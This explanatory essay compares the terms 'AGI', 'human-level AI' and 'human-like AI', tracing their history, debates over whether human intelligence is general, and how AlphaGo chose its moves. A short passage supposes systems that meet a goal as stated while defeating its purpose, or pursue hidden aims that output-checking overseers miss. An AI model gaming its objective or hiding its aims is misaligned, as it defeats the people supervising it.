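# "AGI" or "human-level AI": which term suits systems that may find non-human solutions

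## What do "AGI", "human-level AI" and "human-like AI" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do, or learn to do, a wide range of tasks. Definitions differ on how wide the range must be, how well the system must perform, and which people it is compared with. Human-level AI gets results as good as people's, by whatever method. Human-like AI thinks, learns or has motives in ways similar to people, whatever its level of performance. Many writers treat the terms as synonyms. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, presents a test for "human-level AI" as a test for AGI. Researchers who distinguish the terms disagree about which one to prefer. The disagreement matters somewhat in practice because a machine can match people's results by means that no person would use,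 so someone who predicts its behaviour by picturing a very able person may be wrong.

In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, describes how human chess players divide a position into smaller parts, analyse each part and then work out how the parts interact. The chess programs of his day instead analysed the position as a whole. This took thousands of times as much computation in some cases, and many millions of times as much for Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov. According to McCarthy, beating a world champion this way required examining 200 million positions per second.

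If someone wrote a program that played chess the way humans do and won as often as Deep Blue did, both programs would be at or above human level in chess, but only the new one would be human-like. Neither would be an AGI, since neither could do anything except play chess. McCarthy wrote of "human-level chess programs", so "human-level" alone evidently does not specify how many things a system can do.

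### Breadth, level and manner

The chess case involves three properties: breadth (how many kinds of task a system can do or learn), level (how good its results are compared with people's) and manner (how closely its methods resemble people's).

In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Musser uses a pocket calculator as his example of a machine that is superhuman but narrow, which means it has level without breadth. He contrasts it with the first large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. They could barely put a paragraph together, but people could ask them about nearly anything, so they had breadth without level. Their manner is harder to judge because they learned from human writing.

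A system can also work in a human-like manner without being general or human-level, though this case is less familiar. ACT-R and Soar are cognitive architectures, frameworks for writing programs whose memory and decision steps follow theories of the human mind. A program in such a framework that reproduced the way a seven-year-old subtracts, mistakes included, would be human-like but narrow and poor at arithmetic. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, make the general point that "human-like" and "human-level" are logically independent, since a system may reach human level by means quite unlike people's, or have a human-like organisation and perform far below that level.

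Properties that are logically independent may still be linked in practice. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, argues that predicting text is a special task because it requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so a system that masters language also gains breadth. He adds that brain damage can take away a person's language but leave the ability to do mathematics or play chess, whereas language models have no clean division between language and reasoning. If he is right, these models share people's breadth but acquired it in a different way.

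### What can be non-human in a solution

"Non-human" is ambiguous, as an old exam joke helps to show. *From Here to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy's paper from the late 1990s, retells the joke from a physics journal. A student must find the height of a building with a barometer. The examiner expects the student to measure the air pressure at the top and bottom and calculate the height from the difference. But the student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time the fall, compare its shadow with the building's, lower it on a string and measure the string, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. Although people thought of all these methods, they show that the solution space (all the ways of meeting a stated goal) can be much larger than the part the person stating the goal had in mind.

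Every method in the story gives the same result, a height. What varies is the method, and with the janitor something further goes wrong: the student meets the goal as stated and defeats the purpose of the exam, which was to test knowledge of physics. Result, method and aim can each be non-human in a machine's solution, and one can be so without the others:

- The result is non-human if it is an answer that people had not found or would not choose. The usual example is move 37 in the second game that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016.
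- The method is non-human if no person would or could reach the answer that way. Even where Deep Blue chose a move that any grandmaster would have chosen, it did so by a search that no grandmaster could carry out.
- The aim is non-human if the system works towards something other than what a person doing the task would want. Someone who writes a letter of condolence wants to comfort a friend. A language model that produces the same letter may have had no training except in predicting the next word.

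People who supervise such a system by checking its output will catch a strange result, but not a strange method that produces an ordinary result. A strange aim may go unnoticed until circumstances change.

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights to raise some quantity, called the objective. *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008) gives a small example from the 1980s, in which a network turns English text into sounds and training changes the weights to make the sounds more correct. In reinforcement learning, the system tries out actions, and training adjusts it towards those that score well, such as moves that lead to a win. In both cases the designers choose what to score but do not usually specify how the system should achieve it, so training can produce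 a method that nobody intended. An objective is also not quite the same as an aim, because it is a fact about the training and does not settle what the trained system works towards.

### Where the terms came from

"Strong AI", the oldest of the rival labels, originally referred to a claim about whether computers can have minds, not to any of the three properties. The philosopher John Searle introduced the term in 1980 for a thesis he wanted to refute. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, a compilation of quotations, gives his wording: according to strong AI, "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", one that literally understands. Searle contrasted this with the more modest view that computers are tools for studying the mind. In his sense, strong AI could be false even if a machine outperformed people at everything, because the machine might understand nothing. In 2005 the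 inventor Ray Kurzweil used the phrase differently, for machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence, and contrasted it with "narrow" AI, which equals or beats people at specific tasks.

Mark Gubrud is the first person known to have used the term "artificial general intelligence", in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper on how new technologies might set off an arms race. He defined the "advanced" form as systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace a person in almost any part of an industrial or military operation, from managing a mine to planning a battle. Designers could model such systems on the brain but did not have to, and Gubrud did not require consciousness or any other ability unnecessary for the work. He expected real systems to be "only roughly anthropomorphic"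 and to develop through "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence". The first known definition of AGI therefore specifies the breadth and level of a system's abilities but deliberately leaves open how it achieves them.

AI researchers did not notice Gubrud's paper at the time, and the term reached them by another route. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to AI "with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond". Their working title was "Real AI". Ben Goertzel thought it too provocative since, as he put it in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview, narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel found it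 a little flat but better than the other suggestions. (He dates the book to 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* has him popularising the term in 2007.)

Goertzel and Pennachin had two reasons for not using Kurzweil's term "strong AI". Its natural opposite, "weak AI", is a needlessly insulting name for a program like Deep Blue, and Searle had already given "strong AI" a meaning in philosophy. Goertzel summarizes that meaning loosely, as the claim that we should credit a system with a mind if it behaves as if it had one, whereas Searle's own sentence is about what running the right program amounts to. On either reading, the term raises a question about minds that the editors did not need to settle.

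An early definition, which *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* credits to Goertzel and Legg, describes AGI systems as having some self-understanding and control over themselves. They can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts and learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were created. The definition distinguishes AGI work from specialised programs for chess, diagnosis or driving, and from pure theory about the nature of intelligence. It does not use people as a standard of comparison. Human level was part of the book's subject, but both the name and the definition are based on breadth.

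The term "AGI" was also a criticism of other AI researchers. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces its popularity to frustration with projects such as Deep Blue, which seemed to have replaced the field's original goal with the mastery of single games. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research in those years, calls the term "a pejorative" because it divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time. She points out that some of the narrow work, including game playing, later advanced the whole field. Her objection seems fair when the term is used to judge research programmes, but it doesn't undermine the distinction between narrow and broad systems.

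Goertzel, who uses the term "AGI" himself, accepts that no real system will be totally general, since each will be better at some kinds of problem than others. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, later used this objection to argue for retiring the term. Goertzel's answer is that generality comes in degrees, and he has published a formal definition that separates how general a system's intelligence is from how much intelligence it has. He has been less careful to separate what a system can do from how it does it. In a test he proposed in 2012, which MIRI quotes, a robot enrols at a human university, takes classes "in the same way as humans" and earns a degree. Read literally, the test would fail a machine that learned the whole syllabus in an afternoon without taking the classes.

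McCarthy, who preferred "human-level AI", was objecting to something else. He complained in *From Here to Human-Level AI* that slow progress had led many researchers to redefine AI so that people kept the hard parts of the task. Typically a person decided beforehand which facts were relevant, and the program reasoned only within those limits. McCarthy wanted "human-level" to rule this out by requiring the system itself to cope when nobody has decided in advance what is relevant, as with the barometer. His lecture abstract *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI* adds that taking the redefinitions seriously impedes progress, "especially by students".

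McCarthy did not want the term "human-level AI" to dictate how a system works. In his 2007 article, the aim is programs that can solve problems and achieve goals in the world "as well as humans", and researchers are free to use methods that nobody has observed in people. He saw two routes to this goal, simulating the human intellect and studying the problems that the world presents, and he expected both to succeed eventually. But when a computer needs a great deal of computation to do as well as a person, he took this as proof that its designers do not understand the mechanisms for doing the task efficiently. He thought Deep Blue's victory showed both a high level of play and this lack of understanding.

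Nils Nilsson, another early AI researcher, proposed a way to measure progress towards "human-level AI". In a 2005 paper that Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes at length, he suggested replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform, and the fraction of jobs they can do acceptably measures progress. His sample of 22 jobs, drawn from an official American list of more than 1,500, included dishwasher, paralegal, computer programmer, roofer's helper, geographer and marriage counsellor. He asked colleagues who might find the test too hard what else they took "human-level AI" to mean, given that people do all of those jobs.

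This reply shows how a term that mentions only level comes to imply breadth. People do many things, so a machine at their level must do many things too. But the employment test alone does not require any single system to be broad. A thousand specialised programs, one for each job, could pass it together. Nilsson saw this and argued in the same paper for "general-purpose, educable systems" that can learn any of the jobs. In his history of the field, Nilsson (2010) again preferred general systems, saying he wanted decathlon robots instead of pole-vaulting robots, and he called the specialised kind "niche" systems. The test does not explicitly cover manner, but manner may still matter in some of the jobs, since a marriage counsellor's client might reasonably regard a human manner as part of the result.

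If an expert survey asks when AGI will arrive, the answers may reflect what respondents think of the people who use the word. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom therefore avoided "artificial general intelligence" and the idea of a general "human level" in their survey. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Katja Grace and her collaborators kept the name but defined it as the point when unaided machines can accomplish "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", in wording that EA Forum's *Artificial intelligence* reproduces. Forecasts for the two milestones are not comparable, because the second covers every task rather than most professions and requires machines to be both better and cheaper than human workers. Neither definition mentions how the machines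 work.

"Human-like AI" has a less definite origin. The term is used in the tradition of cognitive architectures and by researchers who think intelligence depends on inner processes as well as performance. Subasioglu and Subasioglu, who argue for that view, want to exclude "mimicry", their term for reproducing the outward signs of an ability without the mechanism it ordinarily requires. They object to performance-based definitions mainly because these give researchers no guidance about what to build. Meredith Ringel Morris of Google DeepMind, whose team graded AI systems by what they can do, told Scientific American that how the systems do it is an important scientific question, but that her team had deliberately set it aside.

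Popular usage has since blurred most of these distinctions. The Foresight Institute's post on Nilsson equates AGI with human-level AI in a parenthesis, then recommends building robots whose minds differ from human ones so that people keep a comparative advantage at some kinds of work. Agüera y Arcas observes that many people who now say "AGI" mean either superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work) or something conscious, which is close to Searle's original idea.

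Choosing a name for the field's goal means deciding whether it should specify how many things a system can do, how well it does them compared with people, or how it does them. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser. If he is right, it is an odd thing to name a goal after. McCarthy, however, said in 2007 that no one yet had a solid definition of intelligence that did not relate it to human intelligence. In the same year, Legg and Marcus Hutter offered one, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which mentions neither people nor methods.

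## Is human intelligence general?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, thinks "AGI" is the wrong name for AI that matches people, because people are specialised. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he argues that people use "AGI" to mean human-level AI, and that the term rests on an unstated assumption that human intelligence is general. He thinks evolution gave our species the abilities it needed to survive and not much else. He still has no doubt that machines will eventually be as intelligent as people in all domains.

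Yann LeCun's simplest evidence that human intelligence is not general is that anyone can buy a $30 gadget that beats them at chess. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he said on a podcast in late 2025 that good chess requires exploring a huge tree of possible moves, and people lack the memory for it. This seems like good evidence that human chess ability has a low limit. It is weaker evidence about the breadth of human intelligence, since people can at least learn chess, along with thousands of things the gadget cannot learn.

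### The scrambled optic nerve

LeCun's better argument is a thought experiment from a 2019 interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If each fibre is either active or inactive, the visual cortex receives a million bits at a time. Neighbouring fibres carry signals from neighbouring points in the scene, and neurons in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbours, which makes it easy for them to pick out something like an edge. LeCun imagines cutting the nerve and inserting a device that shuffles the fibres into a random but fixed order. Signals from neighbouring points would then reach neurons that are far apart in the cortex and not connected to each other. LeCun thinks there is "no way in hell" that a person with this device, even from infancy, would learn to see as well as other people do.

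The shuffle destroys no information, since a second device could put every fibre back in its place. A program can even work out the correct order from the shuffled signals. *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images* (Le Roux, Bengio and colleagues, 2007) showed that about a thousand images were enough for an algorithm to recover the approximate relative positions of about a thousand pixels that had been rearranged in a fixed but unknown way. If LeCun is right about the cortex, it would fail at a problem that a program can solve, at least on a small scale, because it relies on the assumption that things close together in the world belong together and cannot drop that assumption when it is false.

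But nobody has done the experiment, and LeCun's claim is about one part of the brain. A person with shuffled eyes could still learn law or plumbing by ear. An engineer who suspected the shuffle might use the 2007 method to build a device that reverses it, although a million fibres is a much larger problem than a thousand pixels. Being unaffected by the shuffle would not be a sign of greater intelligence either. A simple neural network in which every input connects to every neuron in the next layer learns shuffled images just as well as ordinary ones, because its design doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours. For the same reason, it usually learns ordinary images less efficiently than networks that use this information.

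LeCun adds a counting argument. Suppose the visual system has to learn to answer yes or no to each pattern of input, for example "yes" to patterns that contain a face. Two binary inputs can form 4 patterns, and each pattern can get either answer, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. A million binary inputs can form 2^1,000,000 patterns, a number with 301,030 digits, and the number of possible rules is 2 raised to that number. The visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of these rules. (In the interview, LeCun gives 2^1,000,000 as the number of rules, which greatly understates his case.)

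This is also true of every machine that anyone could build. A device with B bits of storage has at most 2^B settings, so it can implement at most 2^B rules, and implementing every possible rule would take 2^1,000,000 bits. If a system must cover most of these rules to count as general, then no physical system is general. Nearly all the rules are also patternless lists of yeses and noes that nobody would want to learn. LeCun would reply that we dismiss them because we cannot perceive whatever structure they have. He compares them to the motions of individual gas molecules, which we ignore and call heat.

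### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Critics of "AGI" often cite a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns algorithms that search for good solutions by trying one candidate after another. Let X be a finite set of candidates and Y a finite set of scores, and let f be any function that gives each candidate a score. An algorithm a tries m different candidates and may use the scores so far to decide what to try next. Call the resulting list of scores d. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, and any list d,

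Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a gets exactly the list d when the scores come from f, and Σ_f sums this probability over every function from X to Y. The two sums are equal, so any measure of success that depends only on the scores has the same average for both algorithms. Wolpert had already proved a similar result for learning. If we average over all functions with equal weight, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on cases it has not seen.

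A lamp that is either on or off each day can illustrate the result for learning. Ann and Bob see its state on Monday and Tuesday and have to guess its state on Wednesday. Ann always guesses that it will be the same as on Tuesday, and Bob always guesses that it will change.

| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Ann ("same") | Bob ("change") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | right | wrong |
| off | off | on | wrong | right |
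| off | on | off | wrong | right |
| off | on | on | right | wrong |
| on | off | off | right | wrong |
| on | off | on | wrong | right |
| on | on | off | wrong | right |
| on | on | on | right | wrong |

Each of them is right in four of the eight cases, and no other rule would do better. The table also applies to search. Someone looking for a day when the lamp is on will find one on the first try in four of the eight cases, whichever day they check first.

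The result depends on giving all eight rows the same weight. If people in this house tend to leave lamps as they are, the rows in which Ann is right are more common and she beats Bob. The AI researcher François Chollet makes this point about the real world in a passage quoted in Yampolskiy's *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021). He argues that "every possible problem" in the theorem means a uniform distribution over problems, whereas our universe, with its particular laws of physics, is a specialised environment. Yampolskiy also quotes Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick, who argue in a 2017 paper that physics favours unusually simple patterns and that neural networks succeed partly because they suit such patterns. One regularity they list is locality, which the visual cortex relies on in LeCun's example.

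The theorem proves that a learner needs some assumptions about its problems to do better than chance, but not that those assumptions must be narrow. For example, the assumption that nearby things are usually related helps with faces, weather maps and sheet music. The theorem also doesn't rank machines above people, because both have the same average over all possible problems. Yampolskiy suggests that an AI could escape the theorem by choosing among many algorithms, but such a program is itself an algorithm, so the theorem still applies.

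### A measure with no people in it

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments has a mathematical version that avoids the uniform average:

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, which they treat as a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
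- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on some fixed reference computer.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence, the sum of its expected rewards after each has been multiplied by the weight 2^(−K(μ)).

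An environment's weight halves with every extra bit of complexity. Suppose one environment needs a 3-bit program and another a 5-bit program, which gives them weights of 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns the full reward in the simpler environment and nothing in the other gets 0.125 from the pair, and an agent that does the reverse gets about 0.031. Since the weights are unequal, the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply, and some agents score higher than others.

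In the formula, a person would be one more π, and their score would have no special status. An agent's methods don't affect its score, because π specifies only which action follows which history. Two agents that always act alike get the same score even if one searches millions of positions and the other relies on intuition. A solution that no person would choose is still scored only by its reward.

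Nobody can calculate the score, because no program can compute K(μ) for every environment. The weights also depend on the choice of reference computer. Legg and Hutter acknowledged practical difficulties in turning the definition into a usable test. The definition is better understood as an account of what "more intelligent" could mean without a human comparison than as a way to examine an actual system.

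### Does it follow that AGI is superintelligence?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, developed LeCun's complaint into what he calls a proof. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), an early version, opens with LeCun's remark that human intelligence is "nowhere near general". The 2021 paper begins with a company that announces a human-level AI. When a customer asks the AI to multiply 317 by 913 and it fails, the company explains that most people would fail too.

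Yampolskiy defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. He concludes that people are not general, because narrow AI systems can do things that he thinks people could never learn to do without a computer, such as working out a password from the sound of typing or telling from a picture of someone's retina whether they smoke. An AGI restricted to human abilities would be the same as human-level AI (HLAI), so HLAI is at most a part of AGI. An unrestricted AGI could also achieve all three forms of superintelligence described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which are thinking faster than a person, working like a large group of people, and doing what people cannot do at all. Yampolskiy therefore writes "HLAI ≤ AGI = SAI", where SAI stands for superintelligence.

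The first conclusion follows from the definition and the examples, but the definition is so demanding that probably nothing could satisfy it. For any program that predicts the next bit in a sequence, someone can write a second program that runs the first and produces the opposite of each prediction. The first program will be wrong about every bit of the resulting sequence, while a third program that contains the second will predict them all correctly. So every such program fails at something another program can do. Yampolskiy limits AGI to what an agent can learn efficiently, but this does not obviously help, because producing the sequence takes hardly longer than producing the predictions. If he means only agents that already exist, the standard rises every time someone builds a new specialised tool.

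The step from AGI to superintelligence needs a further premise about speed. An agent that could learn anything might still learn slowly, and a machine that needed 500 years to master chemistry would not be a superintelligence in any useful sense. Yampolskiy discusses speed, but to show that some tasks are beyond people, who might not finish learning them in a 120-year lifetime. His definition of AGI does not rule out a machine with the same problem.

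Yampolskiy also concludes that the debate over "takeoff speed", or how quickly AI would go from human level to superintelligence, "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions". A hard takeoff is a very fast one. His conclusion seems clearly wrong. If "AGI" and "superintelligence" are two names for the same thing, no time passes between them, but the debate was about the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, and his own formula distinguishes those two. Whether going from one to the other takes a week or thirty years depends on facts about research, computing power and the systems themselves.

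The paper also claims that an AI needs only to be better than people in a few strategically important domains to be dangerous. This claim is much stronger and does not depend on the definition. If so, someone worried about safety should not wait for a system that meets anyone's definition of general.

### General in principle, specialised in practice

In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly to LeCun's podcast remarks, writing that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder reports that Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he argued that human brains and large AI models can in theory learn "anything computable given enough time and memory", provided they also have the data, because they are approximate Turing machines.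 A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program.

LeCun gave a fuller answer in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, written with three co-authors (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny confusing universal intelligence with general intelligence. They define universal intelligence as acting intelligently in every computable environment, and general intelligence, as Hassabis uses the term, as being able to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. They think people can do neither. Even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, and they aren't sure this is obvious, a brain with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

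Both sides seem to rely on standards that barely distinguish one system from another. With enough time and memory, a home computer from the 1980s can run any program, and no one would call it generally intelligent, so Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet. The sliver argument excludes every finite machine. Hassabis is more persuasive when he turns to what people have done with limited brains. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, is good at chess only by human standards, but Hassabis finds it remarkable that people invented chess at all, and jumbo jets too, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

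Goldfeder and colleagues wrote the paper mainly to replace AGI as the field's goal. They sort existing definitions by whether a system can do its tasks from the start or can learn to do them, and by which tasks count: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. They also set three criteria for a useful definition. It must be feasible, meaning a system could in theory meet it. It must be internally consistent, so a definition that claims generality must be about something general. It must also be assessable, so that researchers can measure progress.

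They judge that all the popular definitions of AGI fail. Legg and Hutter's is not feasible because no finite system can do well in every computable environment. They consider it inconsistent for Dan Hendrycks and his collaborators to describe AGI as matching the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult, because human versatility is not general. They list OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", twice, once under another team's name, and reject it for a different reason each time.

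Some of these verdicts are harsh. Legg and Hutter offered a scale, which can be useful even if nothing reaches the top of it. The charge of infeasibility also rests on the no-free-lunch theorem and on the argument that a system spreading finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. That follows if the system has to prepare for every task separately and in advance, but not if tasks share a lot of structure or the system learns each one only when it comes up.

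They propose a goal based on learning tasks as they come up, which they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI, unrelated to Yampolskiy's use of the abbreviation). Such a system can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to perform useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. They think this goal favours self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting missing parts of its data, and world models, which predict the consequences of actions. LeCun has worked on both for years, though they say the definition does not require any particular design.

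Speed of learning is sensible to measure, and including useful tasks that people cannot do corrects an omission in definitions that refer only to people. But the proposal shares some faults with the definitions it criticises. "Any task humans can do" defines the target by human abilities, and it is as long a list of tasks as any in those definitions. Someone still has to choose which new skills to time. The proposal leaves "utility" undefined and treats the exact definition as largely separate from its argument, but that definition determines which non-human tasks count. Many people already use "AGI" to mean a system that can learn every human task faster than expected, plus others.

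### "Not specific" or "universal"

Chollet had separated these meanings in 2019. In the passages that Yampolskiy quotes, he distinguishes several scopes of generalisation, which is the ability to handle situations that a system has not met before:

- Local generalisation, or robustness, is coping with expected kinds of variation within one task or a well-defined set of tasks. A spam filter that catches new spam messages has it.
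- Broad generalisation, or flexibility, is coping with unforeseen situations across a category of related tasks. A household robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would have it.
- Human-centred extreme generalisation covers the whole range of tasks that fit within human experience. Chollet calls this "generality", and says it is general only "in a limited sense".
- Universality would extend to any task that anyone could practically tackle in our universe.

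Universality is a narrower standard than the no-free-lunch theorem's "any task at all", but Chollet doubts that people meet even that. People are bad at multiplying 10-digit numbers and cannot really think in four dimensions. They are fairly good at finding the shortest route through a set of cities, but when researchers asked for the longest route, they did worse than a very simple rule. Chollet sees general intelligence as a spectrum. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that "general in a limited sense" is a contradiction in terms.

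The objection that human intelligence is not general holds only if "general" means "universal". Steven Byrnes (2022), who works on AI safety, distinguishes two ordinary uses of the word in *Response to Blake Richards*. A general proof in mathematics covers every case, but someone who says that in general Boston has nice weather is not claiming that it never rains. Byrnes reads the G in AGI in the second sense, as "general as in not specific", and people are plainly general in that sense. Shevlin, Vold and colleagues (2019) reach the same conclusion in *The limits of machine intelligence*, where they define general intelligence as the ability to use the same core cognitive resources on a wide range of different tasks. This definition does not require universal scope, and they credit many animals with a degree of general intelligence.

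Byrnes was replying to Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, who had argued on a podcast that no system could be good at literally everything. Richards conceded that the no-free-lunch theorem covers many bizarre tasks nobody cares about, and that there is no such proof for the tasks people do care about. Still, he doubted that one system would ever fold proteins, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and chat about a visit from your grandmother.

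Byrnes suspects that Richards is picturing the wrong kind of machine, one trained model that performs all these tasks itself. Byrnes has in mind a system that, if it cannot fold proteins, downloads a program that can, or reads the literature and invents one. Although folding proteins and directing traffic require very different skills, working out what system would do each job and building it require many of the same ones. Byrnes asks whether the mathematician John von Neumann, given the relevant scientific literature, a computing cluster and 30 years, could build a leading protein-folding program or a robot traffic guard, and answers, "I dunno! But maybe!" Richards had asked whether a system that calls on specialists, as a society does, would really count as an AGI, and Byrnes has no doubt that it would.

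The von Neumann example is a guess, as Byrnes more or less admits, and it does not show that anyone will build such a system. But it weakens the argument that AGI is impossible because specialisation is valuable. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry. Byrnes could accept this and add that a single AI might build both of those specialised systems.

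On his reading, LeCun's argument shows that "general" and "human-level" are different descriptions, but not that "AGI" is an incoherent term. Yampolskiy notes that dolphins, elephants, mice and people are general over different but overlapping sets of domains. A machine could be about as broad as a person over yet another set, lacking some human abilities and having some that people lack.

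## How non-human were the solutions of AlphaGo and its successors?

AlphaGo can only play Go, but people cite it in arguments about terminology because it seemed to play in a way that no person would. During AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016, Quartz wrote that the program's intuition was "not of the human kind", and wondered whether common sense traps people in "a tiny corner of the possible intellectual universe". There is now some evidence about how alien such programs are, because researchers have looked for human concepts inside AlphaGo's successors, used these successors to teach grandmasters, and found ways to beat the programs.

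### How AlphaGo chose a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Each tries to surround more territory than the other and can capture stones by surrounding them. A position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, so no program can examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo dealt with this when it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. The version that played Lee Sedol used a similar approach.

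One neural network, the policy network, proposed moves. DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, trained this network on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online server. It learned to estimate the probability that an expert would choose each legal move. In positions it had not seen during training, it correctly predicted the expert's move 57% of the time.

Another network, the value network, estimated who would win. To train it, DeepMind needed a very large number of games with known results. The team copied the policy network and improved the copy by reinforcement learning, in games against earlier versions of itself. The copy's only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It beat the original in more than 80% of games. The team then used both versions to generate over 30 million new games, took one position from each, and trained the value network to predict the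 winner.

During a match, AlphaGo used both networks in a search that simulated one possible continuation after another. Each simulation began with whichever move had the highest score at that point:

score = Q + 5 × P × √T / (1 + N)

- P is the probability that the policy network gives the move.
- N is the number of simulations that have already tried the move.
- T is the total number of simulations so far.
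- Q is the average result of the simulations that began with the move, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

The search chose the later moves of each simulation by the same rule until it reached a position it had not yet analysed. It then averaged two estimates of that position, one from the value network and one from a fast playout to the end of the game. When the search finished, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often in the simulations.

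An invented example shows how the search can promote a move that hardly any expert would play. Suppose the policy network gives an ordinary move A a probability of 50% and a strange move B a probability of 0.1%. Simulations that begin with A average 0.10, which corresponds to a 55% chance of winning. Those that begin with B would average 0.30, or a 65% chance, but the program sets B's Q to 0 until it tries B. For simplicity, assume that the averages never vary and that every other move is too poor to matter.

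| Simulations so far | Tries of A | Tries of B | Score of A | Score of B | Next try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.05 | A |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.16 | A |
| 1,191 | 1,190 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.39 | B |
| 3,000 | 1,190 | 1,810 | 0.21 | 0.30 | B |

Each try of A reduces A's bonus, while B's bonus grows slowly because it has not been tried. After 1,190 simulations, B's score overtakes A's. B's first result is good, so the search keeps returning to it, and after 3,000 simulations AlphaGo would play B. If B's first result had been −0.20, the search would not have tried it again until after more than 16,000 simulations. Human habits therefore determine how soon the search first tries a move, after which the move's results determine whether the search keeps trying it.

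If the policy network had given B a probability of one in 10,000, the search would not have tried it until after about 49,500 simulations. A program with time for fewer simulations would have missed the move. So AlphaGo depended on human play even when it chose a move that people would be unlikely to make. Silver and colleagues also found that the search worked better with the network that imitates people than with the improved copy, although the copy was the stronger player on its own. They suggest that people pick a more diverse range of promising moves.

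### Move 37 and move 78

Lee Sedol had won 18 world titles when he played AlphaGo in Seoul. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line, a stone placed diagonally above one of Lee's to press it down towards the edge. Players usually avoid this so far from the edge because it lets the opponent take solid territory underneath. According to Quartz, the move was so unexpected that some spectators thought it must be a glitch. Google, which owns AlphaGo's developer DeepMind, put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, said that it went against all conventional teaching and that no experienced human player would have chosen it.

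Lee Sedol said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that merely calculated probabilities, but Move 37 changed his mind. DeepMind quotes him: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, argues that the program must have learned the move's value from playing against itself, since human games could not have taught it. She adds that training involves a lot of chance, and another AlphaGo trained on the same human games might never have explored moves of this kind.

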